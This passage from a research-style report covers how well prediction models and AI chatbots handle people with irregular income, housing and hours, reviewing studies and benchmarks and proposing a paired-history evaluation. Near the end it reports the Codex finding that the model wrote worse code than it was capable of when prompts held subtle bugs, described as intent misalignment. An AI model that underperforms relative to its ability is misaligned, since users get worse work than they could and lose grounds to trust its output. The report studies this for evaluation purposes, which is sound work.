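One remedy is to model the time between observations. A developer can give the model the number of days since the last visit, the number of visits in the past year and whether the person was insured in each month. More complex models can take in a sequence of events with the time between them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a 2026 study, fills in missing laboratory values with a separate model and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions. That check is useful because a model that relies heavily on when doctors order tests may fail at a hospital where doctors order them at different times.

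The meaning of a gap can also change over time. Jail bookings and emergency-room visits fell during the first months of the pandemic, so having few recent ones no longer meant what it had before. The county had to update the Allegheny tool less than three months after launch to restore its accuracy. The county now monitors the data and withholds scores if the inputs or results change unusually.

A better flag for thin records would count the months in which an event such as a hospital visit could have appeared in the county's records. If a man has lived in the county and had Medicaid for 22 of the past 24 months, the absence of hospital visits suggests that he is fairly healthy. If he has been there for only two months, it means very little, and staff should get a warning along with the score. The county could then compare the tool's accuracy for people with many and few observable months.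 Such checks are uncommon. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) found that only nine of 57 papers examined fairness or bias.

Linking records between providers deals with the gaps more directly. If the two hospitals in the asthma example shared data, the clinic would know about the August attack. Allegheny's warehouse already joins health, jail and housing records, so most applicants no longer need a long interview. But linked records would still miss an attack that nobody treated, and the county's warehouse doesn't cover what happens to people outside the county.

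Linking records also reduces people's privacy. Applicants can't opt out of the Allegheny tool if the county has enough data about them, so a psychiatric stay or an old criminal charge can affect their place in the queue. A man told Kuo and colleagues that hospital staff had searched him three times because of what was in his record, and that he had left. A woman said doctors had missed her cancer because they thought she wanted opioids. More linking could create more gaps in the records, because people who expect this treatment may avoid services or give false details, as some domestic violence victims do to hide from their abusers.

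An agency could reduce this risk by sharing only the data needed for a prediction. In the example of the 1,000 patients without visits, the dates when their insurance started and stopped were enough to separate the two groups, so the model didn't need diagnoses from another hospital.

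## How far irregular lives can be predicted at all

Better records would improve many credit, health and housing predictions, but even a lender with complete records can't know that a café will cancel a worker's shifts next month. Developers can fix errors caused by a model's design, but when nobody could have foreseen the outcome, the agency or lender has to change how it uses the prediction.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

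The best-known test of how well models can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020). It used a long-running survey of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

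Teams built their models with the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families they had held back. The score was R²:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Among 160 teams, the best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every family.

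A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winning entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

A model with a low R² can still be useful for ranking people. About 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*. If a model put a tenth of families in a high-risk group and the rest in a low-risk group, an R² of 0.05 would correspond to eviction rates of about 22 percent in the high-risk group and 4 percent in the low-risk group. The high-risk group would include over a third of all evictions, but about 78 percent of the families in it would not be evicted.

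*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey to check whether the original six were an unlucky choice, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a one-variable model was 0.01. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the selected model predicted no better than the average outcome would have.

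Household income over the past year was an exception, with an R² of 0.53. As the researchers expected, outcomes that combined several survey answers were also easier to predict than single answers, because random variation partly cancels out when answers are added together. The same probably applies to uneven pay, so a model might predict a stagehand's yearly pay fairly well but be far off on their pay for March.

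These results come from predictions six years ahead. Social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. But the researchers trained and tested their models on children from the same years, while a model in use has to predict a later period, when the patterns it learned may no longer hold.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues looked for an answer by interviewing 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately included many families whose child had much higher or lower grades than the best model had predicted.

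A model's average squared error is the sum of irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

Suppose a large group of hourly workers have identical records. Next month half of them will earn 1,400 and half 2,600, an average of 2,000. A model trained on too few such workers predicts 1,700. Its learning error is 300² = 90,000, and the irreducible error is 600² = 360,000. Records on more workers could raise the prediction to 2,000 and remove the learning error, but the prediction would still be off by 600 for every worker in the group.

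Adding next month's rota to each record could remove most of the remaining error, so employers partly control how predictable pay is. A shop that publishes its rota two weeks earlier makes its workers' pay easier for both them and lenders to predict.

The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Bella had a happy childhood and was doing well at nine. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella started to struggle at school. No question at age nine could have captured these later events. Lola got better grades than predicted. At the time of the survey, an elderly neighbour was getting her ready for school every morning, but the survey didn't record it. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which greatly understated how bad things were.

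Charles's case comes closest to the problem of treating temporary circumstances as permanent. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement and often playing video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

It is easy to find a reason for bad grades once you know about them, so to reduce hindsight bias, the researchers had someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. But the study covered only 40 families and one outcome, too little to show how much of the total error was irreducible, and it doesn't give a figure.

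As in credit scoring, data on more people can reduce only learning error, and lowering irreducible error requires new facts about each person. But new facts can also increase learning error, because the model has to learn more combinations from the same number of people. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

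Lundberg and colleagues expect most life outcomes to be hard to predict from surveys of this kind, though they allow for exceptions when the time horizon is very short or when an outcome's past value predicts its future value well. Past hourly pay can quickly become a poor predictor of future pay. If the month-to-month carry-over in Ganong and colleagues' payroll records is stable, this month's deviation in pay explains about 32 percent of the variation in next month's deviation, but only about 3 percent of the variation in the deviation three months from now.

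### Predictions that change when a model is retrained

Learning error can also make a decision depend on which people happened to be in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by training 101 models, each on a random sample of the same training data, and having them all classify the same people.

Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models say no and B₁ say yes, then:

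self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

It equals 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. When 82 models predict yes and 19 predict no, it is 0.69.

In one test, the models predicted whether US defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. The problem was much smaller in older US census data, where most people scored above 0.9.

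The researchers suggest combining the models' votes and making no prediction when self-consistency is too low. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75 on the census data, the error rate was 8 percent for the people the system still classified, compared with 17 percent for a single model. It would have been close to 40 percent for the people it left out. But the same minimum would leave almost half of the people in the COMPAS data without a prediction.

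People with irregular lives may get more of these arbitrary answers, but the experiments don't show it. The researchers compared results by race, sex or ethnicity, and didn't measure how much anyone's income, housing or hours varied. A worker with both very good and very bad months may give a model conflicting signals and end up near its cutoff, where small changes in the training data matter most. But someone with steady pay can also be near the cutoff. If a lender's data include only the stagehand's worst month, all 101 models may give the same wrong answer.

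Agreement between models is a poor test of whether they are right. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them barely improved accuracy. Retraining a model can show that a prediction is arbitrary, but not that an unforeseen event, such as the death of a child's father, will make it wrong.

### Models trained on whole life histories

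One objection to the Challenge is that interviews with a few thousand families, conducted years apart, provide too little data to learn from. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) presents life2vec, a model that uses official records on about six million people in Denmark. It represents each life as a sequence of events, such as jobs and diagnoses, much as a language model represents a sentence as a sequence of words. One version predicts whether someone will die within four years. *ASCENDgpt* (2025), a paper on a heart-disease model, reports life2vec's score as 0.41 on a corrected correlation measure, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Life2vec therefore predicts clearly better than chance, but its predictions about any individual are far from certain.

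Several research groups have since built similar models. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes an existing language model that was further trained on survey respondents' life events, written out as text. The histories it generates reproduce known patterns, such as higher pay for people with more education. This shows that the model captures patterns across groups, which is easier than forecasting what will happen to one person.

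The table compares models of this kind with other methods on two tasks. The measures differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Life-history model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to another Swedish municipality within four years | 0.467 | 0.409, for logistic regression on word counts |
| Having a child within three years, from Dutch records | 0.57 | 0.59, for boosted decision trees |

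The Swedish result comes from *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025). The score is the share of people flagged as movers who did move, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Random guessing would score 0.136. At the cutoff the researchers used, the best model found 58.5 percent of the movers, and 42.5 percent of the people it flagged moved.

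*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding test, a Dutch competition to predict who would have a child. Teams could train models on official records for about four million people. The winning model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it flagged had one. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model scored slightly lower on F1, the competition's measure, which is high only when both percentages are high. Entries closed in October 2024, so newer models might do better.

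The winner's F1 of 0.59 was three times that of a simple demographic model, but the comparison exaggerates the winner's advantage. The simple model flagged only people whose predicted chance of having a child was at least 50 percent, while several teams chose cutoffs that maximised F1.

The researchers simulated chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to estimate how much of the error was irreducible. Even a model given each simulated person's age, partnership status and intentions could reach an F1 of only 0.88 to 0.96. Reproductive chance therefore explains part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing facts, imperfect methods, or chance events the simulation left out, such as losing a job or a partner.

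More records of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. A model trained on survey answers from only 987 people did at least as well as the best model based on official records. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. This suggests a lender could learn more by asking a stagehand what work she has already booked than by collecting ten more years of tax records. But her answer may be less reliable than one about having children, because an employer can still cancel the work.

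### Are eventful lives harder to predict?

Researchers seldom break down the results of life-history models by how eventful people's lives were, though the Swedish study comes closest. In its data, 57 percent of the people who moved had already moved between 2001 and 2013, compared with 24 percent of those who stayed. Adding yearly life events to a fixed profile raised one model's score from 0.348 to 0.429. Stark and colleagues suggest that the profile alone worked better for people who didn't move, because their lives were more stable. A person's history of change can therefore improve predictions, but the study counts one move the same as five and doesn't compare accuracy for people with few and many earlier moves.

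The yearly Swedish records also don't show changes within a year. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes a successor to life2vec that gives each event a starting month and a duration. These details could distinguish a three-month job from a permanent one, which makes them a better basis for studying irregular lives than yearly records.

### Making decisions with uncertain predictions

An agency that can't reduce prediction errors can still reduce the harm they cause. In the eviction example, a council could use the high-risk list to offer families help with their rent. Most of them would not have faced eviction, but an unnecessary phone call would do them little harm. If a landlord used the same list to reject tenants, 78 of every 100 families on it would be refused a home even though they would not have been evicted.

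Stating the uncertainty helps staff see when a prediction isn't good enough to act on. Suppose a benefit stops at monthly earnings of 2,200, and an agency has to predict next month's pay for a group of hourly workers, half of whom will earn 1,400 and half 2,600. A single forecast of 2,000 puts everyone under the limit, which is wrong for half of them. A forecast that gives both amounts shows that staff can't settle the claim yet. They could make a provisional payment and correct it when the payslip arrives, with a cap on how much they reclaim each month. If the limit were 3,000, they could settle the claim immediately, because both amounts are below it.

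Decisions that are hard to undo need stronger evidence. A lender can reconsider a refused loan after three months, but a patient who misses treatment because her insurance has ended may not be able to make up for the delay. Predictions also need an expiry date. A school that placed Charles in a lower class for years because of one bad term would have been wrong by the following year, and a forecast based on an hourly worker's recent pay may be out of date within a few months.

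Passing uncertain cases to staff helps only if they can find out something missing from the model's data, such as next month's rota. Staff can't predict a death in the family any better than a model can. If most of these cases involve people with irregular lives, the extra checks could also delay their money, as happened to some British carers with irregular earnings.

An imperfect prediction can still lead to better decisions than human judgement alone. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges with a model in US bail decisions could cut the number of people held before trial by 40 percent without increasing crime. They therefore advise agencies to measure whether people end up better off, as well as how accurate the predictions are.

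When help is very scarce, providing more of it typically does more good than targeting it better, according to theoretical work by Perdomo cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In Allegheny County, a more accurate score could change which homeless households got a place, but most eligible households would still go without.

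## Language models advising people whose circumstances change

Millions of people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about rent, debt and benefits, some before they contact any agency or lender. The language models behind these chatbots have no fixed period for assessing income. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged everyone's income across fortnights by the same rule, which a lawyer could eventually find and challenge. A language model may use a different period in each answer, and it may not state which one. But unlike a formula, it can ask the user what the last few months were like.

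### Four ways the advice can go wrong

The exchanges below are all invented, though some of the people come from earlier examples.

The stagehand tells a chatbot that she earned 3,200 last month and asks how much rent she can afford. The chatbot treats this as her regular monthly salary, applies the common guideline of 30 percent of income and suggests up to 960. Her monthly income averages 2,000 over the year, and the same guideline applied to that figure gives 600. In a slack month she earns 800, which would not cover a rent of 960.

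A shop assistant who works 100 and 60 hours in alternate months asks a chatbot whether she works enough hours to enrol in Medicaid. The chatbot averages her hours, gets 80 and answers yes. But under the new requirement, states check each month separately for applicants, so she fails if she has just worked a 60-hour month at $9 an hour. A chatbot could also make the opposite mistake by testing a single month's income for a seasonal worker, whose income can be averaged over six months.

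Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations. In March, a man mentions his warehouse job and his flat. In August, he complains that his sister's sofa is hurting his back and asks how agency shifts work. In September, he asks for a letter about his Universal Credit claim, and the chatbot lists the warehouse as his employer and the flat as his address. He never said he had left either, but the August conversation made it fairly obvious.

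A freelancer tells a chatbot that she makes about 24,000 a year, has bills of 1,700 a month and wants a budget. The chatbot assumes she earns 2,000 every month and sets aside 1,700 for bills and 300 for savings. But if she earns only 800 a month for six months in a row, she will be 900 short each month and will need 5,400 saved beforehand. Saving that much at 300 a month takes a year and a half. The chatbot would have found the problem if it had asked about her worst recent months.

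The rent and budget answers went wrong because the chatbot didn't ask for a missing fact. The Medicaid answer went wrong because the chatbot didn't know the rule, and the letter went wrong because the chatbot didn't use what the man had already told it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Benefit rules and follow-up questions

The most informative current test is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which covers SNAP, the US food programme. It has 459 scenarios from across the country, and the published scores come from 230 of them. SNAP experts checked the criteria for a good answer to each scenario, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the 50 models with 76.9 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9 percent.

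Some of the benchmark's scenarios involve a change in circumstances, such as a cut in hours that the user may need to report. In a June 2026 study, an earlier set of models averaged 56 percent on the 70 questions about reporting changes and 55 percent on the 43 about income, slightly below their overall average of 58 percent. In one scenario, a user asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and only later in the conversation gives details such as how often the employer pays bonuses. This is similar to the problem of uneven pay, but the user still earns a regular wage and the bonus is a single addition to it. The benchmark has 25 topics, and fluctuating pay is not one of them.

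The June study also tested how much conversation helps. Models averaged 28 percent when they gave a single reply without web search, 33 percent when they could search, and 53 percent when they could converse without searching. Vals AI credits the models' follow-up questions for the improvement, but in the sample conversation it published, the model's first reply contains no questions. The client, played by another language model, asks a string of questions based on a briefing that reads like a list of points a good answer should cover. Some of the gain may therefore come from the client steering the model towards those points.

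The scores are also approximate, because a third language model assigns them. Its marks matched the SNAP experts' marks on 81 percent of a sample of 124 criteria, so a two-point gap between models doesn't mean much.

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tested questioning more directly. It gave models the rules of 82 New York City programmes and had them question a simulated household to decide which ones it qualified for. GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 on F1, the measure used in the Dutch births competition. A method that first turned the rules into a computer program, then asked only for the facts the program needed, raised this to 55.6. GPT-4o is long out of date, so these scores don't describe today's models. But models in the study often decided they were ready to judge before they had all the relevant facts, and that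 error is still worth looking for.

That test can't show how models handle change, because the researchers removed dates and future expectations from the rules, including phrases such as "can commit to", and gave each simulated household one fixed set of characteristics.

A newer test from DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, withholds facts from AI agents that prepare tax returns to see whether the agents ask for them. Claude Fable 5.1 did best of nine models, getting 81.8 percent of the final returns right. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* has models estimate a household's taxes and benefits without tools, using 2026 tax-year rules for its US cases. Both tests are useful for checking yearly calculations, but a model could get a yearly total right and still give the stagehand bad advice about March.

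Earlier work on benefit questions mostly used models that have since been replaced. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes experiments with ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on SNAP and Medicaid policies in seven states. Its summary on the Digital Government Hub reports mixed results from chatbots, which often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested about 45 models on one question, whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible for SNAP. Newer models did much better, but the question concerns a bank balance on a single day.

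A chatbot that fills in forms can turn an outdated fact into a false statement to an agency. Propel's *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP* describes a trial in which testers had ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork complete applications in two states without submitting them. The testers turned off all memory features, which was sensible for a fair comparison but meant the trial didn't test whether an old job or address would carry over from an earlier conversation.

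### Remembering facts that later change

LongMemEval, an earlier and widely used memory test, has 500 questions about long chat histories. In 78 of them, the user updates a fact, according to *MoM* (2026), a paper on a newer memory method. The user states the new fact openly, so a model has to find the latest version but doesn't have to infer that something has changed.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, made the change implicit, as in the case of the man on his sister's sofa. A user might say that he cycles to work every day and, months later, mention that he has broken his leg. The researchers built 400 such scenarios, hid them in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and put three questions to the model about each:

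- whether the old fact is still true, for example whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes it is, such as a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day
- an ordinary request that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for this week

In half the scenarios, the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested, and from CUPMEM, a memory system the researchers built around the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

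| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on change | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Request that assumes it is | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Ordinary request | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2 percent and GPT-5.4 only 15.7 percent. Both companies have released newer models since, so these scores point to a weakness to check for but don't measure how common it is now. In the most worrying result, shown in the middle row, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but when a request assumed the old fact, it mostly answered as if it were still true. People whose lives change frequently probably make such requests by accident, for instance by asking for a budget based on a wage that has just stopped.

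CUPMEM checks old memories whenever new information arrives. It can mark a fact as unknown when the old version is no longer safe to use and nothing has replaced it, which suits someone who has lost a job and not yet found another. Its average of 68 percent is better than Gemini's, but it did worse on ordinary requests, which most resemble normal conversation.

*STALE* is one of the few tests that cover relevant circumstances. Its 104 personal attributes include stable income, working hours, employment and city. But each scenario contains only one change, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover repeated updates or gradual drift. Their instructions for generating scenarios also required the initial fact to be stable and ruled out "fleeting or momentary states".

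Other recent tests also focus on replacing an old fact with a new one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that an ordinary memory system, which looks up the stored notes most similar to a question, gave outdated values 15 to 40 percent of the time when it had to answer. A system that stopped using the old value whenever a new one contradicted it cut this to almost nothing.

*MemConflict* (2026) simulates users whose home, job and health change over time. *DynamicMem* (2026) comes closer to following a user's full trajectory, because it tests a system's knowledge of a simulated user at five quarterly points. Each time, the system gets credit only if it has overwritten the old version of the user's routine or situation and gives the current one.

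A chatbot can replace an old phone number with a new one, but it shouldn't overwrite earlier pay figures when someone's income is uneven. If a stagehand earns 3,200 in October and 800 in November, the October figure is still true, and the chatbot needs both to account for how her pay varies. Keeping only the latest figure is the same design fault that leads some benefit systems to misjudge her. Similarly, someone who sleeps at three addresses in a week has no single current address to store.

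*MoM* separates questions where a newer value has replaced an older one from questions whose answer combines several values, none of which replaces another. Advice about uneven pay usually requires combining values. A model could therefore answer every question about replaced values correctly and still give the stagehand the rent advice in the invented example.

### Preferences that shift after a life event

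A related group of tests covers users' preferences rather than their income or housing. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which has 20 simulated people, more than 180 chat histories and about 6,000 queries. Events in these people's lives change their traits and preferences, and the model has to adjust its responses. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) instead builds 200 users from real social-media activity, but it covers only 30 days per user, which is too short to include both a busy and a slack season.

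*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of these tests, contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A life event, such as a promotion to chief executive, changes some of the user's preferences, but the conversation that mentions the event doesn't state the new ones. The model must then pick the most suitable of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the five fits the old preference.

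The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 percent of the 4,245 questions right, and ten models did worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the test includes only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. Claude Opus 4.5 has since had several successors. When the models got a changed preference wrong, all 25 chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

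Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points for two of the newest models tested. This suggests that the models could use the information but hadn't inferred it from the event. Someone who asks a model for a letter after moving out and leaving a warehouse job might get a better one by stating both changes, though nobody tested this with jobs or addresses.

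Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to check how often real events change people's preferences. They found that 17.5 percent of planned events led to large changes in several related preferences, close to the 15 percent rate used in the simulation. Checking the rate against a survey is better than letting a language model invent it, but the survey does not show how often pay or housing changes.

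### Whether advice is safe for this particular user

Advice that is harmless for a clerk with savings can hurt someone who may have no work next month. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safe for Whom?*, using questions about health and money, including debt and buying a home. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered without knowing anything about the user. Another language model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a person whose profile a health or finance professional had written.

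For highly vulnerable people, the average rating fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question, using either facts people said they would mention or facts professionals considered most relevant. Neither fully eliminated the drop in ratings, so safe advice can't depend on users volunteering the relevant facts.

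One of the profiles describes a gig worker who earns $18,000 a year, with variable pay and irregular hours. This is the closest any of these safety tests comes to covering someone with an irregular life. But the worker also has a very low income, and the study doesn't include an otherwise identical person with steady pay, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from variable pay. The ratings also depend on a language model that the researchers hadn't formally checked against human experts, and the researchers advise caution about the exact numbers.

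Other safety tests set broader standards. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) covers requests that are dangerous for some users, such as questions about fasting, and concentrates on health and legal risks. *WildSEEK* (2026) includes a check on whether an answer would be safe for people in financial difficulty. An answer fails if, for example, it presents leveraged trading without acknowledging that such trading is unsuitable for them. This check would catch reckless investment tips, but probably not a monthly budget written for someone whose income is irregular.

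### Chatbots in benefits work

The best evidence on what happens when people use such advice comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Some saw no suggestions, and the rest saw suggestions that the researchers had written in advance to imitate chatbots of different quality.

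| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

In one study, good chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers answer questions correctly, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds. Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. With perfect suggestions, they got only 65 percent of the hardest questions right, compared with 22 percent on their own. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers got 85 percent of the study's questions right.

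The researchers drew the questions from a set of 770 that reflects common errors in real SNAP cases, including unreported income. For 25 of those questions, the right answer depends on a combination of client characteristics such as age and disability. The characteristics described don't include a history of changing pay. The study measured answers to test questions, so it doesn't show whether clients got the right amount of money.

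Code for America, a nonprofit that works on public services, is developing language model tools for SNAP caseworkers with Anthropic, and the two plan to extend them to reviewing eligibility documents, according to Claw Times, citing the trade publication Nextgov. The report gives no results for clients. A tool that reads payslips could help people who have three employers in a month, but it could also repeat the errors of a fixed rule if it counts income over the wrong period.

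### What the tests leave unmeasured

Eight searches of the preprint archive arXiv and six of the wider web found no test that repeatedly varies a person's income, housing or hours while keeping everything else the same. The searches covered benefits tests, changing memories, shifting preferences and safety for particular users, but none used the phrase "irregular income", so they could have missed a relevant test. They also didn't cover lenders, so they can't show whether lenders use language models to judge fluctuating earnings or how borrowers fare.

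*HouseholdBench* (2026) uses six surveys to test whether models can predict households' spending and income, including how households respond to losing a job. It does not test how well models advise a household. A model might correctly predict that people cut spending after a job loss and still give a freelancer a budget that assumes the same income every month.

Existing results give good reason to suspect a problem. Models have accepted outdated assumptions, judged eligibility before collecting enough information, and given less safe advice to vulnerable people. But these findings come from different tests, and many of the models are no longer current. Testing whether a chatbot gives the stagehand worse advice than the clerk would require giving it both cases, with the same yearly income and bills, and comparing the answers.

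## Designing an evaluation for changing lives

A test that gives a model the stagehand's case and then the clerk's is a paired test, meaning that the two cases differ in only one respect. The design proposed below combines methods that software testers, statisticians and AI researchers already use for other purposes. It is mainly for language models, but lenders and agencies could use most of it to test scores and fixed rules.

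### Pairs of dated histories

Each test case lists every payment, shift and address in a person's history with its dates, along with the date of the question. Testers need this detail to work out the right answer for any assessment window, and a profile saying only that someone earns 24,000 a year and rents a flat would not provide it.

Testers make a pair by moving money or hours between periods while keeping the total the same. The clerk and the stagehand differ only in how their pay is spread. Two stagehands differ only in the order of their months if one alternates good months with bad ones and the other has the same good months in a block. Bills, savings, wording and the number of entries should match within each pair. The clerk's history should list twelve separate payments of 2,000, because a one-line summary could make her case easier to read.

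Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the tester doesn't need to know the right output for every input, only how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. A program that squares numbers, for example, should give the same result for a number and its negative. An evaluation of irregular lives needs both invariance tests, where the answer must stay the same, and directional tests, where it must change in a particular way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) drew this distinction when it applied metamorphic testing to language software.

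| Question | First history | Second history | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is yearly income under 25,000? | 2,000 every month | 3,200 in six months, 800 in six | Yes for both |
| Total benefit over two fortnights | A$600, A$600 | A$300, A$900 | A$500 for both |
| Total benefit over two fortnights | A$1,000, A$1,000 | A$2,000, A$0 | A$100, then A$500 |
| Medicaid application, state checks two months | 80 hours, 80 hours | 100 hours, 60 hours | Pass, then fail |
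| Medicaid application, state checks one month | 60 hours, then 100 | 100 hours, then 60 | Pass, then fail |

The fortnightly benefit follows the invented rules from the Robodebt example, under which a person receives A$500 minus 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. The Medicaid applicants earn $9 an hour, do no other qualifying activity and have no exemption.

A model that ignores timing gets the first two rows right and the other three wrong. Income averaging would do the same. A model that treats any variation as a problem could fail the first two instead, so testers should report results for the two kinds of pair separately.

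The rule also needs a date, because a model may give an answer that was correct last year. Testers can state the rule in half of the questions and omit it from the rest. A model that fails only when the rule is omitted lacks knowledge of the rule, while one that fails even when the rule is stated is more likely to have trouble handling time.

Advice about rent or budgets has no official right answer, but testers can check it against the history. They start with the person's savings, add each month's pay, subtract the bills and the recommended rent, and see whether the money runs out. Suppose the stagehand has 1,000 saved and other bills of 900 a month, and a chatbot recommends a rent of 600. She is 700 short in each slack month. If good and bad months alternate, she can always pay, but if six slack months come first, she runs out of money in the second. The same rent is safe for the clerk,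 who has 500 left over every month.

Some apparent failures will be false alarms. Terragni's group collected 191 relations of this kind from research on language software and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models violated the expected relation in 18 percent of tests on average. But when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62 percent were real failures. In the others, for example, a paraphrase had changed the meaning or two different answers were both acceptable. Questions answered with yes, no or an amount of money avoid much of this problem, but testers should still read a sample of the failures on open-ended advice.

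Pairs also help in testing individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, stress that applying the principle requires first deciding what counts as similar. The clerk and the stagehand have the same yearly income, but their incomes in their lowest months are far apart. Zhao and Ng score each person by how far their prediction is from a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. Someone with no similar people in the data scores zero, the same as someone whose prediction is perfectly consistent, so the researchers report separately how many people had a real comparison. People with unusual histories are the most likely to lack a comparison, which a constructed pair provides.

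### Ability and default behaviour

A model may be able to handle uneven pay but do so only when prompted. To check for this, testers can ask about each history twice, in separate conversations, first as an ordinary user would and then with an added sentence such as "Check how the pay is spread over the year before you answer." They add the same sentence to the clerk's version. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the pay varies or what to do about it.

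A model that succeeds only with the reminder can do the task but assumes a regular life. Such a model fits the definition of "intent misaligned" in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on the programming model Codex. A model is intent misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, although it could produce the preferred output and could tell that the user wanted it. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could have, and the gap was larger in bigger models.

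The definition suggests a third question for each history, such as whether this person would want advice that covers her worst months. A model meets every part of the definition if it answers that question correctly and gives good advice when reminded, but plans for a steady 2,000 a month without the reminder. This is a failure of alignment as well as accuracy, because the user wanted advice that fits her life and the model could have given it.

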